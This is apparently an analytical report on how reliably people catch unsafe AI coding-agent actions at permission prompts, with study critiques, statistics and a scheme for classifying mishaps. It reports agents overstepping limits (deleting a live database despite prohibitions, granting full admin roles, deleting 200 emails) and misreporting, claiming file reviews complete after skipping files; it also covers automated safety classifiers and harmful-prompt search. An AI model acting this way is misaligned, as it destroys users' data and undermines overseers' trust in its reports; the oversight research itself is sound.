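The green check marks beside completed requirements may have been part of the problem. They were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays.

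Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks, they tested something related to the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

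In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example, might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To catch it, a participant had to suspect refunds in particular or read the code closely enough to see that they were missing.

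Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the problem. Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They would probably have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt in most of these cases. Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked were more informative, but mainly when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks.

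Feedback seemed to help. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, and 51% after they were shown how their solutions to those tasks had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and were better at recognising the evidence. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and at least one participant suspected a trap after seeing the results. In ordinary work, people who approve an agent's actions are seldom told which ones they should have refused.

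A second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed, and an agent that verifies its own work may repeat its original mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In four-fifths of those runs, they claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files.

Participants in these two studies had minutes to examine finished work, while someone answering a permission prompt usually has seconds to judge a command that hasn't run yet. The studies' catch rates of 54% and 39% therefore shouldn't replace a measured rate for approvals. But in both settings, more checking or more confidence doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses.

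### Expertise and time

Reviewers need enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but the trend is unsurprising. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. A company that gives coding agents to employees who can't program will therefore probably see them miss more unsafe actions than its developers do, and it can't count on those employees to ask for help.

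The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the action. Almost anyone can tell whether they asked an assistant to buy a lounge pass, but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. Experience with the files involved also matters. An expert who has never seen the `raw-recordings` folder may understand `rm -rf` and still not know the folder has no backup.

There is less evidence on time pressure. Participants in the 36-person study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that an extra five minutes would have helped, because people who find a defect then spend time fixing it. In the earlier interviews, people said they checked less when they were rushed or when a task seemed unimportant, which matches developers' accounts of growing careless. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers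 different amounts of time.

Reviewers may also check less when a task seems unimportant. One participant in the 36-person study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Catch rates from experiments may therefore be too low, although they may be too high if participants suspect a test.

### What to record with a miss rate

Applying the 55.0% miss rate from Hossain and colleagues to a developer's fiftieth shell command of the day would change almost every condition at once. Anyone who publishes or borrows a miss rate should record at least these details:

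- The number of prompts each reviewer had already answered, both in that session and in earlier use of similar products. If there are enough decisions, give separate miss rates for early and late prompts.
- The share of prompts that were unsafe and how far apart they came. One dangerous command in a long session and six in a row are different tests, even if the commands are identical.
- The exact information on the prompt, preferably as a screenshot. This should include the wording of the buttons, whether refusing took more effort than approving, and whether reviewers could open a log or inspect the files.
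- The reviewers' knowledge of the kind of action they were judging and of the files or accounts it affected. A job title or years of using AI agents is a poor substitute.
- The time available, the time people actually took, and whether they were doing other work while the agent ran.

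## How far to trust a study of human approval

A miss rate can be wrong for the people an analyst cares about even when the study fully describes its conditions. A larger study reduces the effect of chance on who takes part and what they happen to do that day, but bias pushes the result in the same direction however many people take part. In studies of human approval, some biases raise the measured miss rate and others lower it, so anyone who designs such a study or uses its result should work out the likely direction of each one.

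### Nothing at stake

The testers in Anthropic's planted-command study worked in someone else's environment, so they would have lost nothing of their own if a command had deleted every file in it. This gave them less reason to read carefully, which would make the measured miss rate too high. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful and the miss rate too low. Hiding which behaviour mattered would have weakened the effect of being evaluated, but would not have given the testers anything to lose.

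An older experiment on online banking gives some idea of how much stakes matter. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times while software made the connection look less and less safe. The software first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, then the picture each customer had chosen as proof that the site was genuine. Finally, it replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised people to leave.

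Some participants played a doctor doing his banking on a Sunday, using a test account. A second group played the same doctor, with an extra paragraph saying that he worried about his password. A third group used their own bank accounts. This is how many entered a password after the final warning:

| Group | Entered the password | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Role-play | 10 of 18 | 56% |
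| Role-play, told that the character cared about security | 12 of 17 | 71% |

Across all three clues, the two role-playing groups combined were significantly less careful than the people using their own accounts (p = 0.037). The plain role-play group on its own was not (p = 0.184), so the result depends partly on the group given the extra paragraph, which would have been expected to be the more careful of the two. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for the gap on the final warning is roughly 1 to 52 percentage points. Schechter and colleagues also left out three account holders who said they had entered their passwords although the software had recorded nothing. The own-account figure ranges from 32% to 44%, depending on how those three are counted.

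Patrick argues in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overstates how often people ignore such indicators in real life, because it neglects the psychology of taking part in research. Schechter and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that their participants may have felt safe in a university building or obliged to finish the tasks for their $25. But the researchers also list reasons why real customers might be less careful than participants, such as having a bill to pay that day.

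Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) found the same problem when they replicated an experiment on browser warnings, reported in *On the challenges in usable security lab studies*. Participants behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life. According to a summary from the researchers' own group, LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), participants attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered. This is weaker evidence than the banking experiment because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

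If having something to lose reduced misses among coding testers by the same proportion as among the bank customers, the 86.4% miss rate would fall to about 50%. If it instead reduced the odds of a miss (misses per catch) by the same proportion, the miss rate would fall to about 68%. There is no good reason to expect either reduction to carry over from passwords to shell commands, but both are much larger than chance alone would plausibly produce.

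Real stakes did little to protect the bank customers when the clue was easy to overlook. All 27 people using their own accounts entered their passwords after the signs of encryption disappeared, and 23 of 25 did so after their chosen picture disappeared. A developer working on their own project might well notice the name `raw-recordings` in a deletion command, but would probably miss the risk in a routine-looking `python3 setup.py`.

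Readers can judge whether participants had a real stake by checking whose files, accounts or money the agent was using and what participants believed would happen if they said yes. Yan's participants, for example, were role-playing, since they oversaw an imaginary trip and were told to treat the job "like supervising a new assistant". The best remedy is to study people on their own work. A bonus that participants lose if they approve something dangerous would also create a stake, but they would then know what to look for.

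Role-play is less of a problem when a study compares two prompts. Schechter and colleagues consider it useful where every group gets the same scenario, because a lack of stakes then affects all of them. By that reasoning, the 22.5-point drop in unsafe approvals that Hossain and colleagues found with a full log is more trustworthy than the 55.0% miss rate they measured with a plain prompt.

### Too many dangers, too easy to see

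Unsafe actions made up 7 of the 18 requests in Yan's study and half of those in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If frequent danger keeps people alert, both studies understate the miss rate for ordinary work. Anthropic's single planted command per session is more realistic, but probably still far more frequent than danger in most people's sessions. Readers can check how common danger was if a report gives the number of safe and unsafe requests each person saw. Study designers can measure the effect by giving randomly chosen groups the same unsafe actions at different frequencies, such as one request in ten and one in a hundred.

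Participants can also learn what to look for before the first request appears. Several questions that Yan asked participants before the simulated day stressed that the user hadn't asked for the action. One described an assistant reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". Anyone who had just answered that question was probably more alert to the same action later, which would again make the miss rate too low. Asking about preferences after the task would avoid this, although people might then adjust their answers to match what they had done.

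Planted commands can also be more obvious than an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic describes its commands as "clearly dangerous". It inserted each one by changing the text of an existing prompt, so the command may have had little to do with the agent's task, which would make it easier to notice. Both features would make the measured miss rate lower than the rate for real mistakes.

An agent's real mistakes tend to look like part of its job. Anthropic gives three examples from its staff's use of Claude Code, all of which the automated reviewer stopped. First, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Second, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Third, during a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods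 (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. To spot the second mistake, a reviewer would need to remember what the user had asked for and know what the role permitted.

A designer can take planted actions from an agent's own sandbox runs, adapt them to the participant's task and keep some of the subtle ones. The study should then list the actions with a miss rate for each, so that readers can use the rates for the actions closest to their own case. Anthropic warns against treating the classifier's 7% miss rate in Apollo Research's tests as its rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The same caution applies to the human miss rate on planted commands.

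### Who takes part

Paid testers don't know the project they are working on. They may not recognise the one folder that has no backup, and if they earn a fixed fee, they have a reason to finish quickly. Both would make the measured miss rate too high. But professional testers look for faults for a living and may read more carefully than a busy developer, so it is uncertain whether the measured rate is too high or too low overall. Hossain and colleagues used unpaid volunteers from social media communities, who had no financial reason to hurry but may have joined because the subject interested them.

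Careful people may also decline to take part. In the banking study, three people refused to sign the consent form and mentioned concerns about revealing their private banking data. Another five couldn't remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions, and Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been protecting their privacy. Without such people, the remaining group looks less careful than bank customers in general. The risk is greater in a study of people's own work, because the researchers ask for access to something private.

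A useful report includes how many people were invited, how many refused, dropped out or were excluded, and how often participants normally use the product. Recruiting regular users is better than recruiting testers. If researchers have permission to use existing logs, they can also check whether people who agreed to take part had previously approved actions more or less often than people who declined.

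### Disagreement about what counts as unsafe

Counting an approval as a miss when the user wanted the action makes the miss rate too high. Suppose a study plants 100 "unsafe" actions, and participants would be happy with 20 of them. They approve those 20 and half of the other 80. The study reports a miss rate of 60%, although participants missed only 50% of the actions they didn't want.

Yan separates whether an action was part of the assigned task from whether the participant wanted it. The two can differ, since a task might require a $35 airport ride that someone would still want to approve personally. After the simulated day, participants marked each action that had gone ahead as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". An action that the participant never authorised and later marked as unwanted is much stronger evidence of a harmful miss than one that was only outside the task.

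Hossain and colleagues made it clearer which requests were unsafe by giving the user in each scenario an explicit restriction, such as to send an auditor only summary totals. A request that breaks the restriction is unsafe whatever the reviewer thinks of it. But most real users never write such a rule, so the study may leave out the ambiguous requests that people find hardest to judge.

Before the study begins, researchers can ask several people who won't see the results to label every action, then publish how often the labellers agreed. They should also publish two miss rates, one for all planted actions and one for those that every labeller called unsafe. Dropping an action after seeing that most participants approved it is a warning sign, even if the explanation sounds reasonable, because it can only lower the miss rate.

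### Language models as reviewers

Replacing participants with a language model is much cheaper, and it works for some questions. Yan describes Janus, a system by Brigham and colleagues that turns one permission decision into a broader rule. A test of Janus with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Whether the simulated users behave like tired people matters little for that finding, but it matters when estimating a miss rate.

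A simulated reviewer usually reads every word of every prompt, so its miss rate is likely to be too low. If its instructions tell it to be cooperative, the error may go the other way. The study should therefore check the model against real people, and it should use enough of them. Suppose the model made the same decision as all ten people in a small check. The share of people it would disagree with could still be as high as 26%, because a simulation that disagrees with 26% of people would match ten in a row about 5% of the time:

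$$(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

High agreement between simulated and real users across all prompts can also be misleading. Claude Code users approve 97% of their prompts, so a program that approves everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss every dangerous command. The useful measure is agreement on dangerous prompts, including those late in a long session. Chen and colleagues checked that the simulated user in *AppWorld-UL* follows its script, but that check can't measure how often people miss dangerous commands.

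### Groups not formed by chance

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more careful than another. Yan lost part of this protection by recruiting more people for the standing-rules group alone. Only 16 of the 35 people in that group came from the original random assignment. The later recruits might have differed in ways nobody measured, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

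The late recruitment appears to have done little damage, because people with rules did even worse by comparison when Yan counted only the original participants. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is wide, though, at 9.8 to 40.2 percentage points. The comparison groups stayed the same, so the 19 later recruits must have blocked more overreach than the first 16. Yan reported both analyses, so readers can check that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the late recruits. Adding people to every group in random order would have avoided the problem, even if the groups had ended up unequal in size.

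Hossain and colleagues showed each of the four displays to 20 participants, but they don't explain how they decided who saw which one. The method of assignment matters as well as the size of each group, because equal groups can come from random assignment or from giving one display to the first 20 volunteers and the next display to the following 20.

The timing of a planted command needs randomising too. Anthropic doesn't explain how its vendor chose when to make each swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The fall in the catch rate over a session would then partly reflect differences between people, and treating it all as fatigue would exaggerate the effect of long sessions.

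### A sponsor with a product to launch

The 13.6% catch rate comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and published the figure in the article announcing automated review as the default. Auto mode had already been available for months. A month before the article, Anthropic's Cat Wu said in a conference conversation quoted by Willison that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", and she promised that evaluations would be published soon. Anthropic therefore had a public claim to support when it published the figure, but the experiment may have been complete before Wu spoke, so this doesn't show that the company decided on the conclusion first.

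A sponsor testing its own classifier benefits if people miss many dangerous commands and the classifier misses few. It can push the results in that direction without falsifying anything, through its choice of commands, testers or figures to publish. In its published account, Anthropic doesn't list the planted commands, mention a preregistered plan (one fixed and filed before data collection) or report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. Without that last count, readers can't tell how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but nobody has said how many of those blocks were correct.

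Press coverage doesn't provide an independent check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the experiment's figures and credits them to Anthropic, and Willison's commentary also works from the published results. Neither includes a second experiment, so an analyst should count both as reports of one result from a company with a stake in it.

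The classifier's advantage over people is still hard to dismiss. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed, a gap far too large to put down to chance. Even if people working on their own projects had caught half of the commands, the classifier would have been well ahead at 89%. But the experiment may exaggerate this advantage, even though both judged the same commands, because testers had less reason to be attentive when the files were someone else's, and whose files they were made no difference to the classifier.

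Anthropic used a stronger safeguard in its work with Apollo Research, which kept one set of attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to block them. A human approval study could similarly have an outside team write the commands, hold the data and publish the results whether or not they favour the sponsor.

### What the margin of error covers

For 143 refusals among 1,053 testers, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%:

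$$0.136 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{1053}} \approx 0.136 \pm 0.021$$

If the vendor repeated the study many times with new testers from the same pool, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the pool's true catch rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which testers took part, not for artificial stakes, obvious commands or differences between the pool and ordinary users. If developers guarding their own files would catch 27%, a larger version of the same experiment would still estimate the pool's catch rate rather than theirs, only with a narrower interval.

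This interval applies only to the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 or more prompts when the dangerous command appeared. If 100 had, and five of them refused it, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 2% to 11%.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, which is reasonable when each person sees one dangerous command. When the same person decides several times, their answers tend to be alike, and seven decisions from one careful person provide less information than one decision from each of seven people. Statisticians call this clustering. They correct for it by calculating an effective number of decisions:

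$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of decisions, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical). In Yan's study, the group that approved every action made 238 decisions about overreach, seven per person. If $\rho$ were 0.3, these would be equivalent to only 85 independent decisions. None of the three studies reports $\rho$, so the next table uses 0.3 as an illustration.

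| Study and setting | People | Unsafe requests per person | Margin if decisions are independent | Margin if $\rho$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | 1 | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 | ±6.2 points | ±10.4 points |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 6 | ±8.9 points | ±14.1 points |

The main analyses in Yan and in Hossain and colleagues account for repeated decisions by the same person. Hossain and colleagues warn that treating their 960 decisions as independent would overstate the study's precision. A reader can often spot this mistake in other work by comparing the number of people with the number of decisions. If a report gives a narrow interval for 20 people and its statistical method never mentions participants, the interval is probably too narrow.

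The unsafe actions planted in a study are a sample, just as its participants are. Having 10,000 people judge Yan's seven overreach actions would give a very precise catch rate for those seven, but would leave almost as much doubt about any other action as a smaller study would. To describe an agent's mistakes in general, a study needs many different unsafe actions as well as many people, though each person needs to see only some of the actions.

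### Deceiving participants

People who know that a prompt is fake won't respond to it naturally, so studies of this kind usually involve some deception. Schechter and colleagues had a rule that they could deceive participants only into believing they were less secure than they were. The bank connection looked unprotected, but the software kept it encrypted and never recorded a password. Review boards at Harvard and MIT approved the plan. Participants agreed to let the researchers observe their actions, but the consent form didn't mention passwords. In a debriefing, the researchers explained the false warnings and how to recognise a real attack.

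Studying people without their consent may give more realistic results, but they can feel wronged. Schechter and colleagues describe a study in which Jagatic and colleagues sent students fake emails that appeared to come from friends. The emails got responses from 72% of recipients, compared with 16% for messages from an unknown address. The researchers hadn't asked for permission beforehand, and many students said they felt angered and violated.

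A planted prompt follows the banking study's rule as long as nothing dangerous runs. Anthropic's met that condition, though its article doesn't mention an ethics review or a debriefing. Yan reports having no access to a review board, but obtained consent and used a simulation with no real accounts.

Planting fake prompts in someone's real work can also do harm. When Anthropic's vendor changed the text of a prompt, an approval could do no damage because it was given in a test environment. On a person's own computer, if they approved the changed text and the original command then ran, they would never have agreed to that command. A debriefing that teaches people that alarming prompts are tests may also lead them to approve a real one. Participants need to know exactly when the study has ended and that no more fake prompts will appear.

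### A study on real work

The most useful next study would recruit regular users of a coding agent who already answer permission prompts by hand. Participants would agree to a three-month study of how people work with agents, and would be told clearly that some prompts might be simulated. Knowing this will make people more careful at first, but three months gives the effect time to fade. Researchers could check whether it has faded by comparing how participants answered ordinary prompts before and after joining.

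An outside team would collect unsafe actions from the agent's sandbox runs, adapt them to typical projects and have independent labellers rate them. Each participant would see one planted prompt after a random number of ordinary ones. A random half of the participants would be asked to approve an unsafe action, and the rest a harmless one that looked equally unusual. If people refused both kinds equally often, they would be reacting to the oddness of the request, and the catch rate alone would overstate how well they recognise danger.

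When the planted prompt appeared, the software would hold back the agent's real request, record the participant's answer and run nothing. Whatever the answer, the participant would then see a message that the prompt was simulated, their files were safe and there would be no more simulated prompts. The message could also include questions about whether they had suspected a test and whether they would have wanted the action. The agent's real request would appear next, for the participant to approve or refuse.

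Before recruiting anyone, the team would register the main measure, which is the share of planted unsafe actions that people approve, and the rules for excluding participants. It would also fix the sample size. For a margin of five percentage points, whatever the miss rate turns out to be, the calculation is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

The study would therefore need 385 people who see an unsafe prompt and another 385 who see a harmless one. If they saw an average of 200 ordinary prompts before each planted one, the study would cover about 154,000 ordinary prompts. That is impractical in a laboratory, but people who use an agent every day would together see that many in a few weeks of normal use. The automated reviewer could judge the same planted actions in the background, which would allow a comparison with people's decisions on real projects with realistic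 stakes.

Some bias would remain, because people who agree to such a study may be more careful than those who decline, or less protective of their files. Researchers could avoid deception by labelling prompts that users have already answered and counting how many of the unsafe ones they approved. But if one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, researchers would have to label about 385,000 prompts to find 385 unsafe ones, and they would need to know enough about each user's project to tell which were dangerous.

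## Counting harm when the user asked for the risky action

A miss rate covers actions that the agent proposed and a person could have refused. It measures little of the harm from actions that the person requested. If the user types "delete raw-recordings", confirms the prompt and loses the interviews, an analyst could record an unsafe action by the agent, a miss by the reviewer or a mistake by the user. Recording all three would count one loss three times, so analysts need to decide how to classify such cases before they start counting.

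### A procedure for classifying a mishap

Each mishap needs two answers: where the risk entered, and what the user did about the harmful action.

1. Write down what the user had asked for before the harmful action, including any limits set earlier in the session. Leave out what the user said afterwards, since people describe their instructions differently once something has gone wrong.
2. Decide where the risk entered. It entered through the **user** if carrying out the instruction as written would do the harm, or if the instruction left out something that only the user knew. It entered through the **surroundings** if a file, website, account or tool made an ordinary step dangerous. It entered through the **agent** if the agent chose a harmful step that neither the instruction nor the surroundings called for. Record every entry point that applies.
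3. Record what the user did about that particular action. The user requested it, approved it at a prompt, had approval switched off, or was never asked.

A request has to name both the action and its target, so "Free up some disk space" is not a request to delete `raw-recordings`. An action that the user requested and then approved counts as requested, because the approval mostly repeated a decision the user had already made. Bypass mode and standing allow-rules count as approval switched off. "Never asked" covers actions that the product lets through even when approvals are on. It also covers actions in sessions that start in automated review by default, since those users may never have chosen the setting. The record for those actions notes that a model approved them.

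Whether the user requested an action and whether the user approved it are independent questions. An agent can go beyond what the user requested and still get approval, and a user can request something disastrous in a product that would run it without an approval prompt.

### Malicious, careless and incomplete instructions

Risk that enters through the user comes in three forms, and an analyst should keep them apart because different safeguards work against them.

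An instruction is **malicious** if the user intends it to cause harm. For example, an employee who has just been dismissed might tell the agent to wipe the team's shared drive. An approval prompt would not prevent this, because the person answering it wants the damage.

A **careless** instruction names the harmful action, but the user hasn't checked a fact that matters to the decision. For example, the owner of the interviews asks the agent to delete the folder, wrongly believing that a backup exists. An approval prompt helps here only if it tells the user something new, such as that no backup exists.

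An **incomplete** instruction omits a limit or fact that would have ruled out the harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

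The hardest distinction to make is between an incomplete instruction and overreach. The developer named no budget, but the dataset was only 35 megabytes, and the agent never checked its size, the price or what was already running. A reasonable test is whether the agent could have found the missing fact. If it could, the agent and the user are both responsible for the mishap. If only the user knew, as with a verbal promise to keep a folder until Friday, the user is mainly responsible, although an agent about to do something irreversible could still have asked.

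Another case from the same collection is easier because the instruction was complete. A developer told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file, and the system then failed to start.

Even careful users give incomplete instructions. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation, which would defeat the purpose of asking in ordinary language. In their example, a user wants a restricted account on a server. The agent creates it but also turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

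Reviewers often can't distinguish the three forms using a transcript alone. The dismissed employee and a manager clearing out an obsolete drive might type the same sentence.

### What the collections of mishaps count

Three collections of reported mishaps give some idea of how often each kind appears, but their counting rules differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers damage to files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents in ten settings, from coding to payments, for ROGUE-AI, their system for re-creating them. Al Hasan and Biswas searched the public issue trackers of coding tools.

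| Collection | Cases | Treatment of the user's request | Causes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | 290 reports, February 2024 to March 2026 | Leaves out cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action | Several |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents, January 2025 to October 2026 | Leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted | One, the closest to the agent's decision |
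| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures, from 16,586 issues | Doesn't infer what the user intended, since reports often omit the prompt | Several labels for the type of failure |

Of the 290 reports in the file-damage collection, the model contributed to 168, the harness (the product's own software, including its permission rules) to 218 and the user's review to 105. These counts overlap, with an average of about 1.7 contributors per report. Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 had actions approved automatically and 31 had an uninformative prompt, so at least six had both.

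In most of the 105 reports, the user had turned the prompts off and had nothing to read, so the reports don't show that careless reading caused 36% of the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also has no separate category for clear prompts that users skimmed, which is what the approval experiments measured. Because the collection leaves out explicit requests, it can't show how much damage comes from actions users request.

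Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents, verified 244 and kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Checking mattered because reports could be wrong about the cause. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use. Most of the rest were demonstrated attacks and vendors' own tests. Nobody attacked the agent in 62 of the 72, and only two involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23), and unchecked authority (21), in which the agent did roughly what the user asked but took a high-impact step that would normally need someone's confirmation. Unchecked authority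 is the catalogue's closest category to harm that the user requested. Its count probably understates such harm, because labellers could use the category only when no other cause applied.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents violated an instruction or constraint in 221 of their 547 cases (40.4%), carried out destructive operations in 134 (24.5%) and got around an access control in 100 (18.3%). Over 65% of the cases arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Nobody counted how many bugs agents fixed without trouble, so this doesn't show that bug fixing is riskier than other work.

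For the same reason, none of these percentages is a rate of harm per task. The collections also probably miss most harm from actions the user requested. People complain when a tool does something they didn't ask for, but they have little reason to report that it deleted a folder they told it to delete.

The classification works on individual cases, though the reports often leave gaps:

| What happened | Where the risk entered | What the user did |
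|---|---|---|
| A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after the user had repeatedly forbidden changes without permission | Agent, and surroundings (development work shared the live database) | Was never asked |
| An email agent lost the instruction to only suggest deletions when it condensed its record of the session, then deleted more than 200 emails | Agent | Was never asked |
| A user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project | Agent | Had a safeguard switched off |
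| An agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small dataset | User (no budget given) and agent (never checked the size) | Not reported |
| An agent changed a configuration file after being told only to add code | Agent | Not reported |

### Tests that start from harmless-looking instructions

Sandbox tests can supply the denominator that the collections lack. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a set of 300 tasks on a simulated desktop, all with instructions that look harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the surroundings, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the danger appears when the agent carries out the instruction, for example by sending someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

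Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. They counted submitting personal details to a phishing page as harm, but not just visiting it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. All six open-source models that operated the computer on their own exceeded 90%. These models are no longer the newest, so the figures are more useful as an example of one way to count harm than as a description of current agents.

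Counting the worst of three runs makes the rate higher than a user would meet in one attempt. For Opus, 48.0% is 144 tasks, and it caused harm in all three runs of 89 of them. The other 55 went wrong once or twice. The share of single runs that caused harm is therefore between

$$\frac{89 \times 3 + 55 \times 1}{900} \approx 36\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{89 \times 3 + 55 \times 2}{900} \approx 42\%$$

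Ding and colleagues call the 141 tasks "agent-initiated harms", but a user who says "send this file to the supplier" has requested the action that leaks passwords. An analyst who excluded user-requested harm might therefore remove many of these tasks. Excluding them can make an agent look worse. Removing all 141 would raise Opus's harm rate from 48.0% to 54.7%, because it did worse on the remaining tasks, where the danger was in the surroundings.

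When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the harm rate fell substantially because the better-trained models recognised and refused them. A test that uses only openly malicious requests will therefore tend to understate the harm from careless and incomplete ones.

The same loss of context can happen inside a product when one model plans the work and passes small steps to another. On 43 tasks selected because Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused them when working alone, a rerun with the original instruction produced harm in 27.9%. When Sonnet received the planner's list of steps instead, the rate was 79.1%. The planner had split the person's request into steps that each looked routine, and Sonnet received only those steps.

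Jones and colleagues searched for harmless instructions that lead agents to cause harm. Their software, AutoElicit, takes an ordinary computer task, proposes a plausible harm and slightly changes the instruction. It then revises the wording based on the agent's behavior, while checking that the instruction remains realistic and harmless. Claude 4.5 Haiku eventually caused harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications.

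These rates measure how often a search succeeds. If a user has a 2% chance of using a bad wording and the software tries 50 independent wordings, it will find at least one bad one about 64% of the time. The work by Jones and colleagues shows that many ordinary tasks have a harmless-looking version that goes badly, and these versions make good test cases. It doesn't show how often real users write them, so an estimate of harm in ordinary use shouldn't use the 72.5% figure.

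### Grading real sessions by severity and request

Anthropic's comparison of manually approved and auto-mode sessions is the closest thing to a measurement of unrequested harm in ordinary work. Its two scales, for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it, give four groups when reduced to two levels each, shown here with invented examples:

| | User explicitly asked | User did not explicitly ask |
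|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | "Delete the test folder", which held an hour of useful notes | The agent deletes the notes while tidying up |
| Serious harm | "Drop the production database", given for the wrong server | The agent drops the production database while fixing a login error |

Only the group at the bottom right counts towards the published figures, which were 6.3% for manually approved sessions and 2.4% for automatically reviewed ones.

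Grading the request separately from the approval is the right choice for estimating harm. In a manually approved session, the user may well have approved the harmful command. If approval counted as a request, the figures would leave out most of the harm that inattentive users let through, and manual approval would look safe because people approve so much. But we can't attribute all of the 6.3% to inattention, because some of those actions may have run under an allow-rule without a prompt.

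Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged every session counted, so the percentages depend on how many other sessions they flagged. Suppose the same amount of work produced 20 seriously harmful sessions under each setting. If the systems flagged 317 manually approved sessions and 833 automatically reviewed ones, the figures would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of serious harm was the same. There is no sign that this happened, but Anthropic's published percentages can't rule it out.

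The grader was a model, and its errors could move the gap either way. If it wrongly put 1% of sessions in the serious, unrequested group under both settings, the true figures would be about 5.3% and 1.4%, and their ratio would be nearly four instead of 2.6. If it sometimes mistook a user's approval for a request, it would have undercounted harm mainly in the manually approved sessions. Having people check a few hundred sessions, and publishing their agreement rate, would help show how much these errors affect the gap.

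Even if the gap is real and doesn't just reflect which users chose each setting, it covers only harm that nobody requested. Automated review probably has a smaller advantage when the user asked for the action, because Claude Code's classifier can accept an explicit request as permission. The relative difference in total harm between the two settings is therefore probably smaller than the relative difference between 6.3% and 2.4%.

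### The PocketOS deletion

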